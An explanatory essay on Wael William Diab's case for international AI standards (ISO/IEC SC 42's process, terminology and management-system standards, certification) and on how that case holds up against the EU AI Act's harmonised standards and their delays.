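# Wael William Diab on international standards as a foundation for AI regulation

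## Who Diab is and how international AI standards are made

Wael William Diab is a US technology strategist who chairs ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the committee that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. SC 42 belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva organisations whose members are national standards bodies. An international standard sets out terms, methods or requirements that those bodies have agreed on. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Diab argues that these standards should still give regulators a common technical base and keep different countries' rules from diverging. How far that can work depends a good deal on who writes the standards and what legal force they have.

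Diab has spent his career in industry. Credo AI's *Wael Diab*, a speaker biography for a conference on responsible AI, lists more than twenty years as an executive at Fortune 500 companies in Silicon Valley, more than 885 patents, degrees in electrical engineering and economics from Stanford, and an MBA from Wharton. The OECD's AI policy site has nearly the same text on its page *Wael Diab*, so the text, including the patent count, probably comes from Diab himself. ISO says his term as chair runs to the end of 2027, which would give him roughly ten years in the post.

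### The committee

JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, created SC 42 in 2017 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok. According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), the founding resolution also appointed Diab as chair, and he has been the only one. The boards that supervise technical work at ISO and IEC still had to approve the new committee, and ISO's board sent comments. SC 42 addressed the comments at its first meeting, in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, and the boards completed its founding that May.

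One of the Beijing resolutions added societal concerns to the committee's programme. ISO's board passed a resolution approving this, while IEC replied that its original approval already covered them. This step was important to Diab's later argument, because a committee confined to interfaces and performance tests would have little to offer a regulator worried about a biased hiring tool.

SC 42's remit is to write AI standards and to guide the other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. It guides them mainly through horizontal standards, which apply to every sector. A committee for health informatics or financial services can use these as the basis for its own standards. SC 42 also runs joint working groups with several of those committees, including one on functional safety with the IEC committee for industrial systems.

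ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, holds the secretariat and supplies the committee manager, Heather Benko. ANSI is also the US national body, so the chair and the administration come from the same country. The working groups, which do the drafting, are more mixed. In 2025 their convenors came from Ireland, the United States, Japan and China. SC 42 had 75 national bodies by then, up from just under a dozen at the start.

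In some countries the national body is a government agency, but ANSI and its British counterpart, BSI, are not. Expert committees, rather than the bodies' staff, write the standards, as BSI (2023) stressed in a presentation. At the time, ART/1, the British committee that mirrors SC 42, had 118 experts from universities, companies large and small, government, consultancies and non-profits. Committees like this one decide what their country will propose and how it will vote.

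### From proposal to publication: ISO/IEC 22989

The committee's terminology standard is an example of how the process works. ISO/IEC published it in 2022 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, but people in the field call it 22989, its number, because most SC 42 titles begin with the same words.

A project begins as a proposal, which the committee's members vote on. If they accept it, experts in a working group write a working draft. According to ISO's chart of stage codes, the working draft then becomes a committee draft, which national bodies comment on. If the comments are negative enough, the committee can send the draft back to the working group. Once the committee is satisfied, the text becomes a draft international standard (DIS) and goes to a twelve-week ballot. A final draft then goes to an eight-week yes-or-no vote,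 after which ISO and IEC publish the standard.

The DIS ballot is the main test, and every full member of ISO may vote in it. The committee's participating members, or P-members, must vote. To be approved, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. A draft that fails either condition returns to the committee for more work.

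Thirty-five countries voted on 22989 at this stage, Diab said in ANSI's 2022 interview *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization*. He did not give the split. If all 35 voted yes or no, the draft could have passed with at most eight votes against. Diab put more emphasis on the kinds of people involved, naming academics, regulators, ethicists, application developers and people with legal backgrounds alongside the technologists. The ballot cannot confirm his description because it records countries, not professions. An ethicist would have influenced the text earlier, through comments and drafting.

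ISO/IEC 22989 came out in July 2022. It is 60 pages long and free to download. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Other entries cover data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. Later chapters describe the life cycle of an AI system, from inception to retirement, and the roles around it, such as producer, customer and "relevant authorities".

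The entry on general AI defines it as AI that performs a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. A note below the definition adds that many people use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. The note was probably a compromise, included because neither usage had enough support to replace the other.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms for other documents to use, so it contains very little that a company could pass or fail. By contrast, a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, contains requirements that an auditor can check. Diab therefore made a modest case for the terminology standard, telling ANSI that even technologists from neighbouring fields misunderstand each other and that regulators and users were now involved too.

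The standard appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and by February 2024 SC 42 was preparing amendments to add generative AI to it and to a companion standard on machine learning. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), an entry in the German standards body's project database, work on a second amendment began on 26 October 2025. A process with several rounds of comment and two international ballots seems unlikely to keep pace with the technology, and a regulator who uses the standard's vocabulary is subject to the same delay.

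ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rulebook. It took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1. The new edition keeps the sequence of stages that ISO/IEC 22989 went through.

### Votes, consensus and the chair

Diab (2024) summed up participation in ISO and IEC as "one country one vote" in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, a slide deck for the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. A country with dozens of AI companies has the same single vote as a country with none. This is a large part of why Diab can present the standards as international rather than as the preferences of one industry or bloc. However, equal votes do not bring equal influence, because the experts have settled most of the text by the time of the Draft International Standard (DIS)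 ballot. A national body that sent no one to the working group has been able to change the text only through the comment rounds.

ISO and IEC also use "consensus" in a narrower sense than everyday speech. They define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. BSI's presentation quotes the note to this definition: "Consensus need not imply unanimity." A country can therefore vote against a standard that is still published as a consensus document. When Diab or anyone else describes a standard as the agreed position of the participating countries, the agreement is consensus in this sense.

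The chair has substantial duties but little power over the content of standards. Under the Directives that applied for most of Diab's term, a chair had to act in a purely international capacity and could not also serve as a national body's delegate on the same committee. The chair runs the meetings. At the committee-draft stage, the chair judged, in consultation with the committee manager, whether a text had enough support to move on, which can matter when opinion is divided. The chair also shapes how the committee plans. In the 2025 planning round, Diab designed the template in which each subgroup sets out its future projects, and the subgroups were free to add to it.

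Diab cannot adopt a standard, block one that has the votes, or commit a national body or a government to anything. Ordinary committee decisions need a simple majority of the P-members voting, according to an earlier edition of the rules hosted online by Metanorma, a publishing project for standards. Diab's statements about regulation are therefore those of a well-placed advocate, and the committee's members do not have to agree with them.

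### Law, standard, report, framework

Discussions of AI governance often confuse kinds of document that differ in who writes them and whom they bind. A law binds because a legislature or another authorised public body has enacted it, and courts or agencies enforce it. An international standard comes out of the process above and binds no one by itself. Its sentences containing the word "shall" state what an organisation must do to claim conformity.

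SC 42 also publishes technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), technical report 24028 on trustworthiness, surveys threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them. It explicitly does not specify what levels of trustworthiness a system should reach, so a regulator could not test a product against it. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, like an ISO standard, but NIST, the US government's standards agency, issues it alone, and other countries have no vote on it.

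A voluntary standard gains legal force when a body with legal authority refers to it in a rule. Suppose a health ministry rules that hospitals may buy diagnostic software only from suppliers certified under a particular standard. The standard itself is unchanged, but suppliers without a certificate can no longer sell this software to hospitals. The ministry creates the obligation, while the standards committee still writes the technical content. If the rule cites a dated edition, later amendments have no effect until the ministry updates the reference. If it cites the standard without a date, the committee's amendments in effect revise part of the ministry's rule.

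The European Union has a more elaborate version of this. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies, drafts standards to support the EU AI Act. Once the EU has referenced a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the law.

Adoption by a standards body is different from this kind of legal reference. The European bodies adopted the terminology standard without modification in CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2023), and the national standards organisations of 34 countries must make the text a national standard. This duty does not extend to companies that build or sell AI.

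Trade law also gives governments a reason, though a weaker one, to look to ISO and IEC before writing their own technical rules. In the foreword to the new Directives, ISO/IEC (2026) point out that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. Broadly, WTO member governments should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and suit the purpose, but this does not turn any standard into law.

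### The record of Diab's views

Readers have to piece together Diab's argument from short texts of uneven value, because he has not set it out in a book or a long paper on regulation.

Two sources are the most important. The ANSI interview of December 2022 gives Diab's answers at some length, though ANSI edited them for clarity and style. In September 2023, ISO published an article under his name, which a trade magazine for auditors later reprinted in full. In the article, Diab links standards directly to AI regulation without being prompted by an interviewer.

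It is harder to tell whether the ETSI slides of February 2024 express Diab's own views. He presented them as chair, and they describe his "ecosystem approach" of turning regulatory, ethical and business needs into technical requirements. But whole sentences from the slides also appear in the committee's annual business plans, including ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), which the committee sends to JTC 1 for review. The committee may well have borrowed the wording from Diab, since a phrase about AI changing how we "live, work, and play" appears in his 2022 interview and again in the plans for 2024 and 2025. Where the wording overlaps, it is safest to treat it as the committee's official position, which Diab endorses. The business plans on their own are evidence of what SC 42 does and wants, but only indirect evidence of what its chair thinks.

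He has also given the overview of SC 42 at the committee's public workshops. One programme, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, lists him on the same day as speakers on the EU AI Act and NIST's framework. The programme shows which audiences the committee was bringing together, but it gives only the titles of the talks, so it doesn't show what the speakers argued.

Most of the later material is second-hand. APEC (2025), reporting on a conference of Asia-Pacific economies in Incheon, paraphrased Diab as saying that AI standards are still evolving and that economies which take part now can help shape them. *Scaling AI With Global Standards*, from the company AIQURIS, is an undated summary of a podcast interview with him. It mentions more than 70 participating countries. SC 42 had 65 national bodies in September 2024 and 75 a year later, so the interview probably took place in 2025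 or later. The summary's references to faster adoption and lower risk may be the company's wording as much as his.

Some statements that sound like Diab's come from others. A magazine article from the Polish standards body, PKN (2024), predicts that some voluntary standards will probably become a basis for future regulation, and introduces Diab in the next paragraph. The prediction fits his views, but the article does not attribute it to him. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, jointly issued the Seoul Statement on AI in December 2025, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

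## Diab's argument that standards give regulators a technical base

Diab's case rests on four claims, which he makes across the 2022 interview, the 2023 article and the 2024 slides. He argues that AI developers and regulators need a common vocabulary, and that standards improve when many kinds of people from many countries write them. He also argues that a committee can turn social and legal demands into technical requirements, and that certification lets outsiders check whether an organisation behaves responsibly. Diab seldom addresses objections to these claims, so some of the replies have to come from SC 42's documents or from IEC.

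### A common vocabulary

In December 2022 Diab told ANSI that "it becomes increasingly important that everyone speaks the same language", and he called the terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, a building block for sector standards. A hospital regulator and a bank regulator who both start from it will at least share a definition of "machine learning".

Agreeing on terms does not settle what the law should require, though. ISO/IEC 22989 defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. By that definition, a lending model that turns down people with unpaid debts is biased, and so is one that turns down women. Most legislatures would allow the first and forbid the second, but they could not base that distinction on the definition.

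A borrowed definition can also be broader than a legislature wants. A law that copied the standard's definition of an AI system might cover fairly ordinary forecasting software. Legislators would then have to narrow the definition, and two countries could narrow it differently.

In the same interview, Diab said that government bodies "have the ability to utilize" SC 42's work when they develop guidance on AI. If he means only that, the vocabulary saves regulators some drafting and prevents some misunderstandings, but they still decide what to require. This is probably the easiest of his four claims to defend, mainly because it is so modest.

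### Who takes part

Diab also told ANSI that a wide mix of participants makes a standard "stronger in the long term". In September 2023 he went further, describing international standards as resting on "the input and voices of all stakeholders". A regulator can draw legitimacy from that broad input, though Diab doesn't use the word.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has grown. The figures below come from ANSI's introduction to the 2022 interview, the slides Diab prepared for ETSI, and the subcommittee's 2025 business plan.

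| | December 2022 | February 2024 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National bodies | 52 | 64 | 75 |
| Of these, P-members (must vote on drafts) | – | 39 | 49 |
| Liaisons | over 50 | over 60 | over 85 |
| People at plenary meetings | up to 250 | over 250 | about 250 |

The 2025 plan also reports more than 800 individual experts; the 2022 interview has no comparable figure. More than a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. Nearly all the growth after February 2024 was among participating members (P-members), which supports Diab's argument because observers can join a committee and then do very little.

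The number of national bodies rose by 44% in under three years, but plenary attendance stayed at around 250 people. Before the April 2026 plenary, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) put the expected turnout at more than 35 national bodies, about half the membership of the previous autumn. A country that misses a plenary may still have contributed through the working groups, but the membership figure probably overstates how many countries are active.

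The liaison figure needs similar care because liaisons, which are other committees and outside organisations that follow the work, can comment on it but have no vote. They include UNESCO, but also ISO's dentistry committee, which SC 42 added in April 2023 according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). In 2025, only 26 of about 85 liaisons were in the two categories for outside organisations that take an active part.

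SC 42's participation figures do not break down the 800 experts by employer, so it is unclear how many come from AI companies and how many from consumer groups, unions or charities. Industry may have a large share, because a standard takes years of meetings and a large AI company can pay for an expert's time far more easily than a charity can. Figures for JTC 21 could not replace the missing data, because its members are all European.

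The *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* from BIS, India's national standards body, includes academics and staff of a non-profit AI institute, so India's experts do not all come from industry. Several entries carry the note "No further response" beside a standard that the person had offered to work on, so some of the 800 experts may be registered but inactive.

China's effort is much larger. Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) reported nearly 400 registered Chinese experts in ISO and IEC's AI work, though that count may cover more committees than SC 42. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that China's market regulator worked with leading companies and research institutions to lead 29 foundational standards, and coordinated 15 technical bodies on another 49 for particular sectors. China has only one vote on each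 SC 42 draft, but leading a project lets it influence the text well before the ballot.

In November 2024, SC 42 listed thirteen working group convenors, counting both sides of its joint groups. Eleven were from high-income countries, one was from China and one was from South Africa.

Wide membership can still bring in concerns that a smaller group would miss. Standards New Zealand, for example, says it contributed to ISO/IEC 42001 on the ethics of indigenous language and culture, particularly Māori, a subject that a committee of the five or six largest AI producers would be unlikely to start with.

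Diab responds to the representation problem with outreach. He told ANSI that SC 42's free workshops reach people who "may otherwise not engage in standards development", and he invited anyone interested to contact him. In the Seoul Statement, ISO and its partners similarly undertook to strengthen an inclusive community of stakeholders. SC 42 could publish a breakdown of its experts by employer, which would be better evidence of representation than either the workshops or the Seoul commitment. For now, the evidence that "many countries" take part is much stronger than the evidence that "all stakeholders" do.

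### From social demands to technical requirements

The most distinctive part of Diab's case is what he calls the ecosystem approach, in which SC 42 addresses ethical and social concerns while the technology is still developing. He said in December 2022 that this "will help ensure that regulatory requirements are addressed". In the ETSI slides he contrasts it with older IT standards, which began with a well-understood problem and concentrated on performance, then dealt with cost, security and privacy later. With AI, people are working out the uses, the business case and the standards at the same time.

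For a fuller account, Diab refers his ETSI audience to "Transforming industry and society through beneficial AI", his December 2022 article for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Many of the society's members work with regulators to get medical products approved.

The slides summarise the approach in a diagram that runs from demands to finished products. Unwanted bias in hiring software is a useful example to trace through the diagram.

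The diagram begins with demands from the sector that will use the system, from regulators and policymakers, from society, and from business. For a hiring tool, the employer wants software that suits its vacancies, equality law forbids discrimination, applicants expect fair treatment, and the vendor wants to keep costs down.

SC 42 then "assimilates" these demands, in the diagram's term, considering where people will use the system. It has to work out which parts of the problem are technical and which are common to many sectors. Bias suits a horizontal standard because unequal treatment is a problem in lending and health care as well as in employment.

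Next, the committee writes the horizontal documents. On bias it began with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 of 2021, which NorwAI, a Norwegian research centre, summarises in its guide to AI standards. In October 2021 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a new project on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression (systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number). The project was still under way in February 2024. The 2025 business plan lists it among the year's publications, as ISO/IEC 12791, so this step took at least three years.

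After that, groups outside SC 42 take over the work. Sector committees write their own standards based on the horizontal ones, while open-source projects and companies use the documents directly. The diagram ends with systems running in factories, hospitals and banks. At this stage, the vendor of the hiring tool applies the techniques in the bias standard to its data and model.

At some point in this process, someone has to decide how much bias is acceptable, and of what kind. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's criteria. A tool that makes no errors will pass 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a difference of 20 percentage points. To bring both rates to 40%, it would have to reject ten qualified men and pass ten unqualified women.

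A technical standard can explain how to calculate error rates and selection rates. It is a political question which of these rates a society wants to equalise and whether the employer's criteria were fair to begin with. The word "unwanted" in the project's title implies that someone has already settled these questions, but Diab's diagram includes no step for settling them. The diagram also lists regulatory requirements alongside business targets without ranking them.

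Diab does not address this directly, but IEC stated in a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact that its standards are not meant to drive public policy, though they can help governments carry it out, for example when a law refers to them. Regulators choose whether to refer to a whole standard or only parts of it. This division of labour is sensible if the legislature sets the limit, say a maximum gap in selection rates, and takes the method of calculation from the standard. It works much less well if the law requires only "appropriate" measures against bias, because the standards committee, or the company applying its standard, then ends up choosing the limit.

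Regulators should also keep in mind that SC 42 wants people to use more AI. Diab's slides list faster adoption and responsible adoption as the approach's two results. Oclarino (2021), in *Enabling an AI-Ready Culture*, likewise introduced the approach as a way to accelerate adoption. This aim isn't improper, but a committee that holds it is unlikely to advise against a use of AI altogether.

### What a certificate covers

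When ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, ANSI (2023) quoted Diab as saying that it "will enable certification, increase consumer confidence in AI systems" and support broad, responsible adoption. SC 42 had set up an advisory group on the idea for the standard in October 2019 and approved the project a year later.

The standard applies to organisations that provide or use AI products and services. It requires them to set up an AI management system, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes as the connected parts of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for meeting them. The requirements follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, which quality management standards have long used.

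A bank that uses a model to decide on loans, for example, would plan by adopting an AI policy, assessing the risks, considering how the model could affect applicants, and choosing controls. It would then run those controls, such as reviewing the training data before each new version of the model. It would check by monitoring results and auditing itself, and act by correcting what went wrong. In his slides, Diab singles out the choice of training data as an extra process that an organisation using AI has to manage, because the results of machine learning depend on that data.

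An auditor from a certification company looks for evidence that the cycle operates. She reads the policy and the risk assessments, interviews staff, and examines a selection of records. If the bank's procedure calls for a data review, she checks who did it, what they found and what the managers did about it. She does not normally run thousands of loan applications through the model to see whom it rejects. The standard also gives the bank considerable freedom to set its own objectives, so two certified banks could treat the same applicant quite differently.

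A certificate therefore covers how an organisation runs its processes, and a model can behave badly despite them. Diab's slides are precise about this, referring to the "auditability of the process" and to customers who may not trust a supplier. His line about confidence "in AI systems" is less precise, and certifiers have a commercial reason to be less precise still. When the testing company DEKRA announced its accreditation to certify organisations' AI governance programmes, in *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), it added that this helps customers demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Good governance makes safe AI more likely, but an audit of governance programmes does not show that the AI is safe.

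The distinction matters more when companies turn to standards before the law is ready. White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reported that speakers at a 2026 summit thought organisations might be doing this while frameworks such as the EU AI Act were still developing. A regulator could not treat the certificate as proof that a product is safe, because nobody would have tested that.

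SC 42 has since filled some of the gaps. In the year to September 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Any certificates issued before then rested on the general rules for management system auditors. The committee is also working on standards for testing AI systems. In April 2026 Enterprise Singapore announced a proposal for a standard method of testing generative AI, covering benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Such standards could eventually give regulators evidence of how AI systems behave. The evidence of an organisation's diligence that ISO/IEC 42001 provides is still useful to an inspector trying to find out how a failure happened.

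### The 2023 article

Diab made his broadest claim in "Forging a positive AI mindset", a September 2023 article for ISO. He wrote that standards that incorporate the outcomes society wants serve as "a foundational framework for developing, deploying and regulating AI systems". Nine months earlier he had said only that governments were able to use SC 42's work. The later claim is also hard to reconcile with IEC's assurance that standards do not drive policy, because somebody has to choose the outcomes that a standard incorporates.

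He supports the claim by comparing AI to cars. He argues that early motoring was contentious and dangerous until "we built a system with guardrails that made cars safer", and that AI now needs the same. He does not say who "we" were. Cars became safer partly through engineers' voluntary standards and partly through compulsion. In the United States, Congress provided for mandatory federal safety standards in 1966, almost sixty years after the Model T went on sale. Crash tests also measure what a car does in a collision, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to an inspection of the manufacturer's management. The history of the car is therefore a better argument for technical standards backed by law than for voluntary ones, and it suggests that such laws can take a very long time to arrive.

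Diab also calls standards "the interface between technological possibilities and societal expectations". The metaphor comes from engineering, and his biography in the trade magazine that reprinted the article mentions work on networking technologies. Devices from rival manufacturers can exchange data because an interface specification fixes what each must send and accept. Society's expectations are not settled in this way. In the hiring example, some people expect equal selection rates and others expect the tool to pass exactly those who meet the criteria, and no specification can satisfy both. The metaphor fits better once a legislature has chosen between these expectations.

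The article is weakest on what causes AI's problems. Diab writes that problems of data bias, poor transparency and privacy are "driven by unscrupulous use of the technology, not the technology itself". Some are, but five months later he told his ETSI audience that a machine learning system may give different results depending on its training data. A scrupulous company that trains a hiring tool on its own past decisions can unintentionally reproduce an old preference for men. One of Diab's slides, which credits Accenture, lists "inadvertent algorithmic consequences" among the common ethical issues with AI.

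"Unscrupulous" normally implies bad intent, and the rest of Diab's case does not depend on bad intent. The article is a short opinion piece against what he sees as too much attention to risk, and "use" could charitably be read to include careless choices of data. But an unscrupulous company can ignore a voluntary standard. Data reviews, impact assessments and audits are most useful to organisations that mean well but could still do harm, and the slides describe this situation much better than the article.

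## How the argument fares under the EU AI Act

In his February 2024 slides for ETSI, Diab described SC 42's work on trustworthiness, which covers risk, bias, robustness and human oversight, as "Key for regulatory landscape (e.g. EU AI act)". He did not explain how. He may have expected the European standards bodies to adopt SC 42's texts, or only to draw on them.

The Act is a good test of Diab's argument because the EU did roughly what he recommends. Its legislators wrote general requirements into law and left much of the technical detail to standards. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most extensive obligations fall on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. High-risk systems include hiring software and many systems for law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

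### How a standard gains legal force

Article 40 of the Act gives harmonised standards their legal effect. According to the European Commission's published answers on AI standards, the procedure starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC. For the AI Act, the request covers risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

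JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings to check whether the drafts match the law, but don't write them. A draft goes to a public enquiry, where people outside the committee can comment, and normally to a formal vote. After publication, the Commission compares the text with the Act and, if satisfied, places a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which of its clauses cover which legal requirements.

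The reference creates the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements listed in the annex unless they can prove otherwise. A provider can demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but it then has to build the argument itself. The presumption covers only the requirements listed in the annex, so following a standard on logging is no defence against a complaint about training data.

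SC 42's procedure has no equivalent of the Commission's check. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers JTC 21, reports that the Commission reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and listed the changes it would need before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. The check partly answers the worry that a standards committee will end up making political choices, but doesn't remove it, because the legal requirements the Commission compares the draft with are often general themselves.

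### Three routes to a European standard

JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 text, develop one jointly with SC 42, or write its own. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reproduces JTC 21's internal dashboard from August 2024, which shows all three routes. The committee's stated policy was to limit divergence and save time by using international work "wherever possible", and to write European standards where necessary or more efficient.

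The table follows some of the main projects from that dashboard to the newsletter of December 2025.

| Route | Project | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | ISO/IEC 22989, terminology | European standard published | Amendment on generative AI approved with comments |
| Adopt | ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on risk management | European standard published | – |
| Develop jointly | ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Drafting | Enquiry open until February 2026 |
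| Develop jointly | ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | Drafting | Published by ISO and IEC |
| Write in Europe | Quality management (EN 18286) | Drafting | Enquiry open until January 2026 |
| Write in Europe | Risk management | Drafting | Still drafting |
| Write in Europe | Trustworthiness framework | Drafting | Split in two, with enquiries expected in January and February 2026 |

The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC allow the European bodies to adopt an international standard in full. They also allow the international and European bodies to develop one text together and vote on it in parallel. For the logging and transparency projects, the international side led the drafting.

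ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists the "applicability" of these agreements among the challenges from 2023 that the committee had successfully resolved. The plan doesn't explain what the difficulty was. Part of it may have been institutional, since each agreement links one international body with one European body, while SC 42 and JTC 21 are both joint committees. SC 42 responded by revisiting the question at a plenary with support from ISO's staff, continuing to refine a group on cooperation with JTC 21, and inviting the Commission to speak at meetings. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists the same challenge again, so it evidently had not been resolved. Cooperation was continuing on "a considerable number of projects", and so were discussions with the ISO/IEC secretariat and JTC 1's leadership.

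A standard supporting the AI Act also has to fit that particular law, which creates a legal difficulty for standards meant for every country. In a smaller project on the 2024 dashboard, JTC 21 had begun work on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices, and wanted to continue it jointly with SC 42. This required a new proposal without the European references, which is reasonable for an international text.

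International texts can still be used despite this difficulty. For medical devices, the EU has referenced European editions of the ISO standards on quality management and risk management, which add an annex linking them to EU law. JTC 21 could in principle have adopted an SC 42 text in the same way if it had matched the AI Act closely enough.

By September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop the most important texts, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context". The dashboard lists ISO/IEC 42001 with the note "Will not be harmonised by the EC". JTC 21 could still adopt that standard as an ordinary European one, and it sent the text out for enquiry for this purpose in November 2025, but adoption alone would not create a presumption of conformity.

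Even when SC 42's texts enter the European system, they are often secondary to a European standard. The two committees have joint projects on logging and transparency, but JTC 21's own trustworthiness framework also covers both subjects. They also worked together on ISO/IEC 12791, on treating unwanted bias, and JTC 21 then started a separate standard with requirements for managing bias.

Some of the work was done separately because of timing. SC 42 suggested developing a report on data governance jointly, but JTC 21's version was already too far along. SC 42 has still clearly influenced the European work. According to the dashboard, the quality management standard builds on several ISO/IEC standards, including 42001. Adam Leon Smith was editing both the quality management standard and the joint standard on logging. SC 42 has had much less success, however, in supplying the documents that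 carry legal weight.

### Two ideas of risk

The Commission explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires. According to Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office had indicated as early as May 2024 that the two were not fully aligned. Diab's own slides help explain the mismatch, since they distinguish an "organizational approach to risk", with ISO 31000 as the example, from a "product safety approach".

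ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning those of the organisation. Suppose a company discovers that its hiring software rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. It estimates a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing €2 million, an expected loss of €20,000. Repairing the software would cost €100,000. If the company counts only its own money, it can accept the risk and document the decision properly.

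ISO 31000 doesn't require anyone to reason this way. The company could make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 directs it to consider effects on people outside the organisation, but the company still decides how much those effects count.

Under the product safety approach, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm traditionally means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. This approach is closer to the Act because it starts from the person who might suffer the harm. It works well for a robot arm that could hit a worker. Hiring software causes no such injury, so a conventional safety analysis would find almost no risk.

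The Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but it covers more kinds of harm, requiring providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unequal rejection can violate an applicant's right to non-discrimination even if it costs the company nothing, so the €20,000 is the wrong figure to start from.

SC 42 had considered such harms, but its guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, follows ISO 31000. JTC 21 could therefore adopt that guidance as a European standard and still need another risk management standard for the Act.

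The European standard has been difficult to write too. In 2024 JTC 21 set up a group on risk acceptability, meaning how much risk may remain after a provider has taken precautions. In December 2025 the committee was still finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. If European experts working from a single law disagree this much, SC 42 would probably not have settled the question any faster.

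### The delay

By autumn 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. Their technical boards met on 14–16 October and asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. But if the enquiry went well, the draft could skip the formal vote, and comments made during the enquiry would have to wait for the next edition. The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

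At JTC 21's plenary the following month, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. A small drafting group makes better use of the available experts but somewhat reduces the broad participation that Diab regards as a strength of standards. Openness has remained a concern, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the standards process, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

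The law also had to change, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. A standards committee's progress would then have helped determine when companies had to comply with them. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force later that month.

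The rules for hiring tools and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. If a standard is still missing by then, providers will have to comply without it.

Late standards were one of several reasons for the postponement. The legislators also cited delays in setting up national authorities and in producing guidance and common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are not available. Still, the postponement shows that slow standards can delay a law that relies on them for its technical detail, a risk in Diab's approach that he does not discuss.

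The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, did not appear until July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17. It became a harmonised standard in the legal sense on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision referencing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC described it as one of the first building blocks, alongside standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects.

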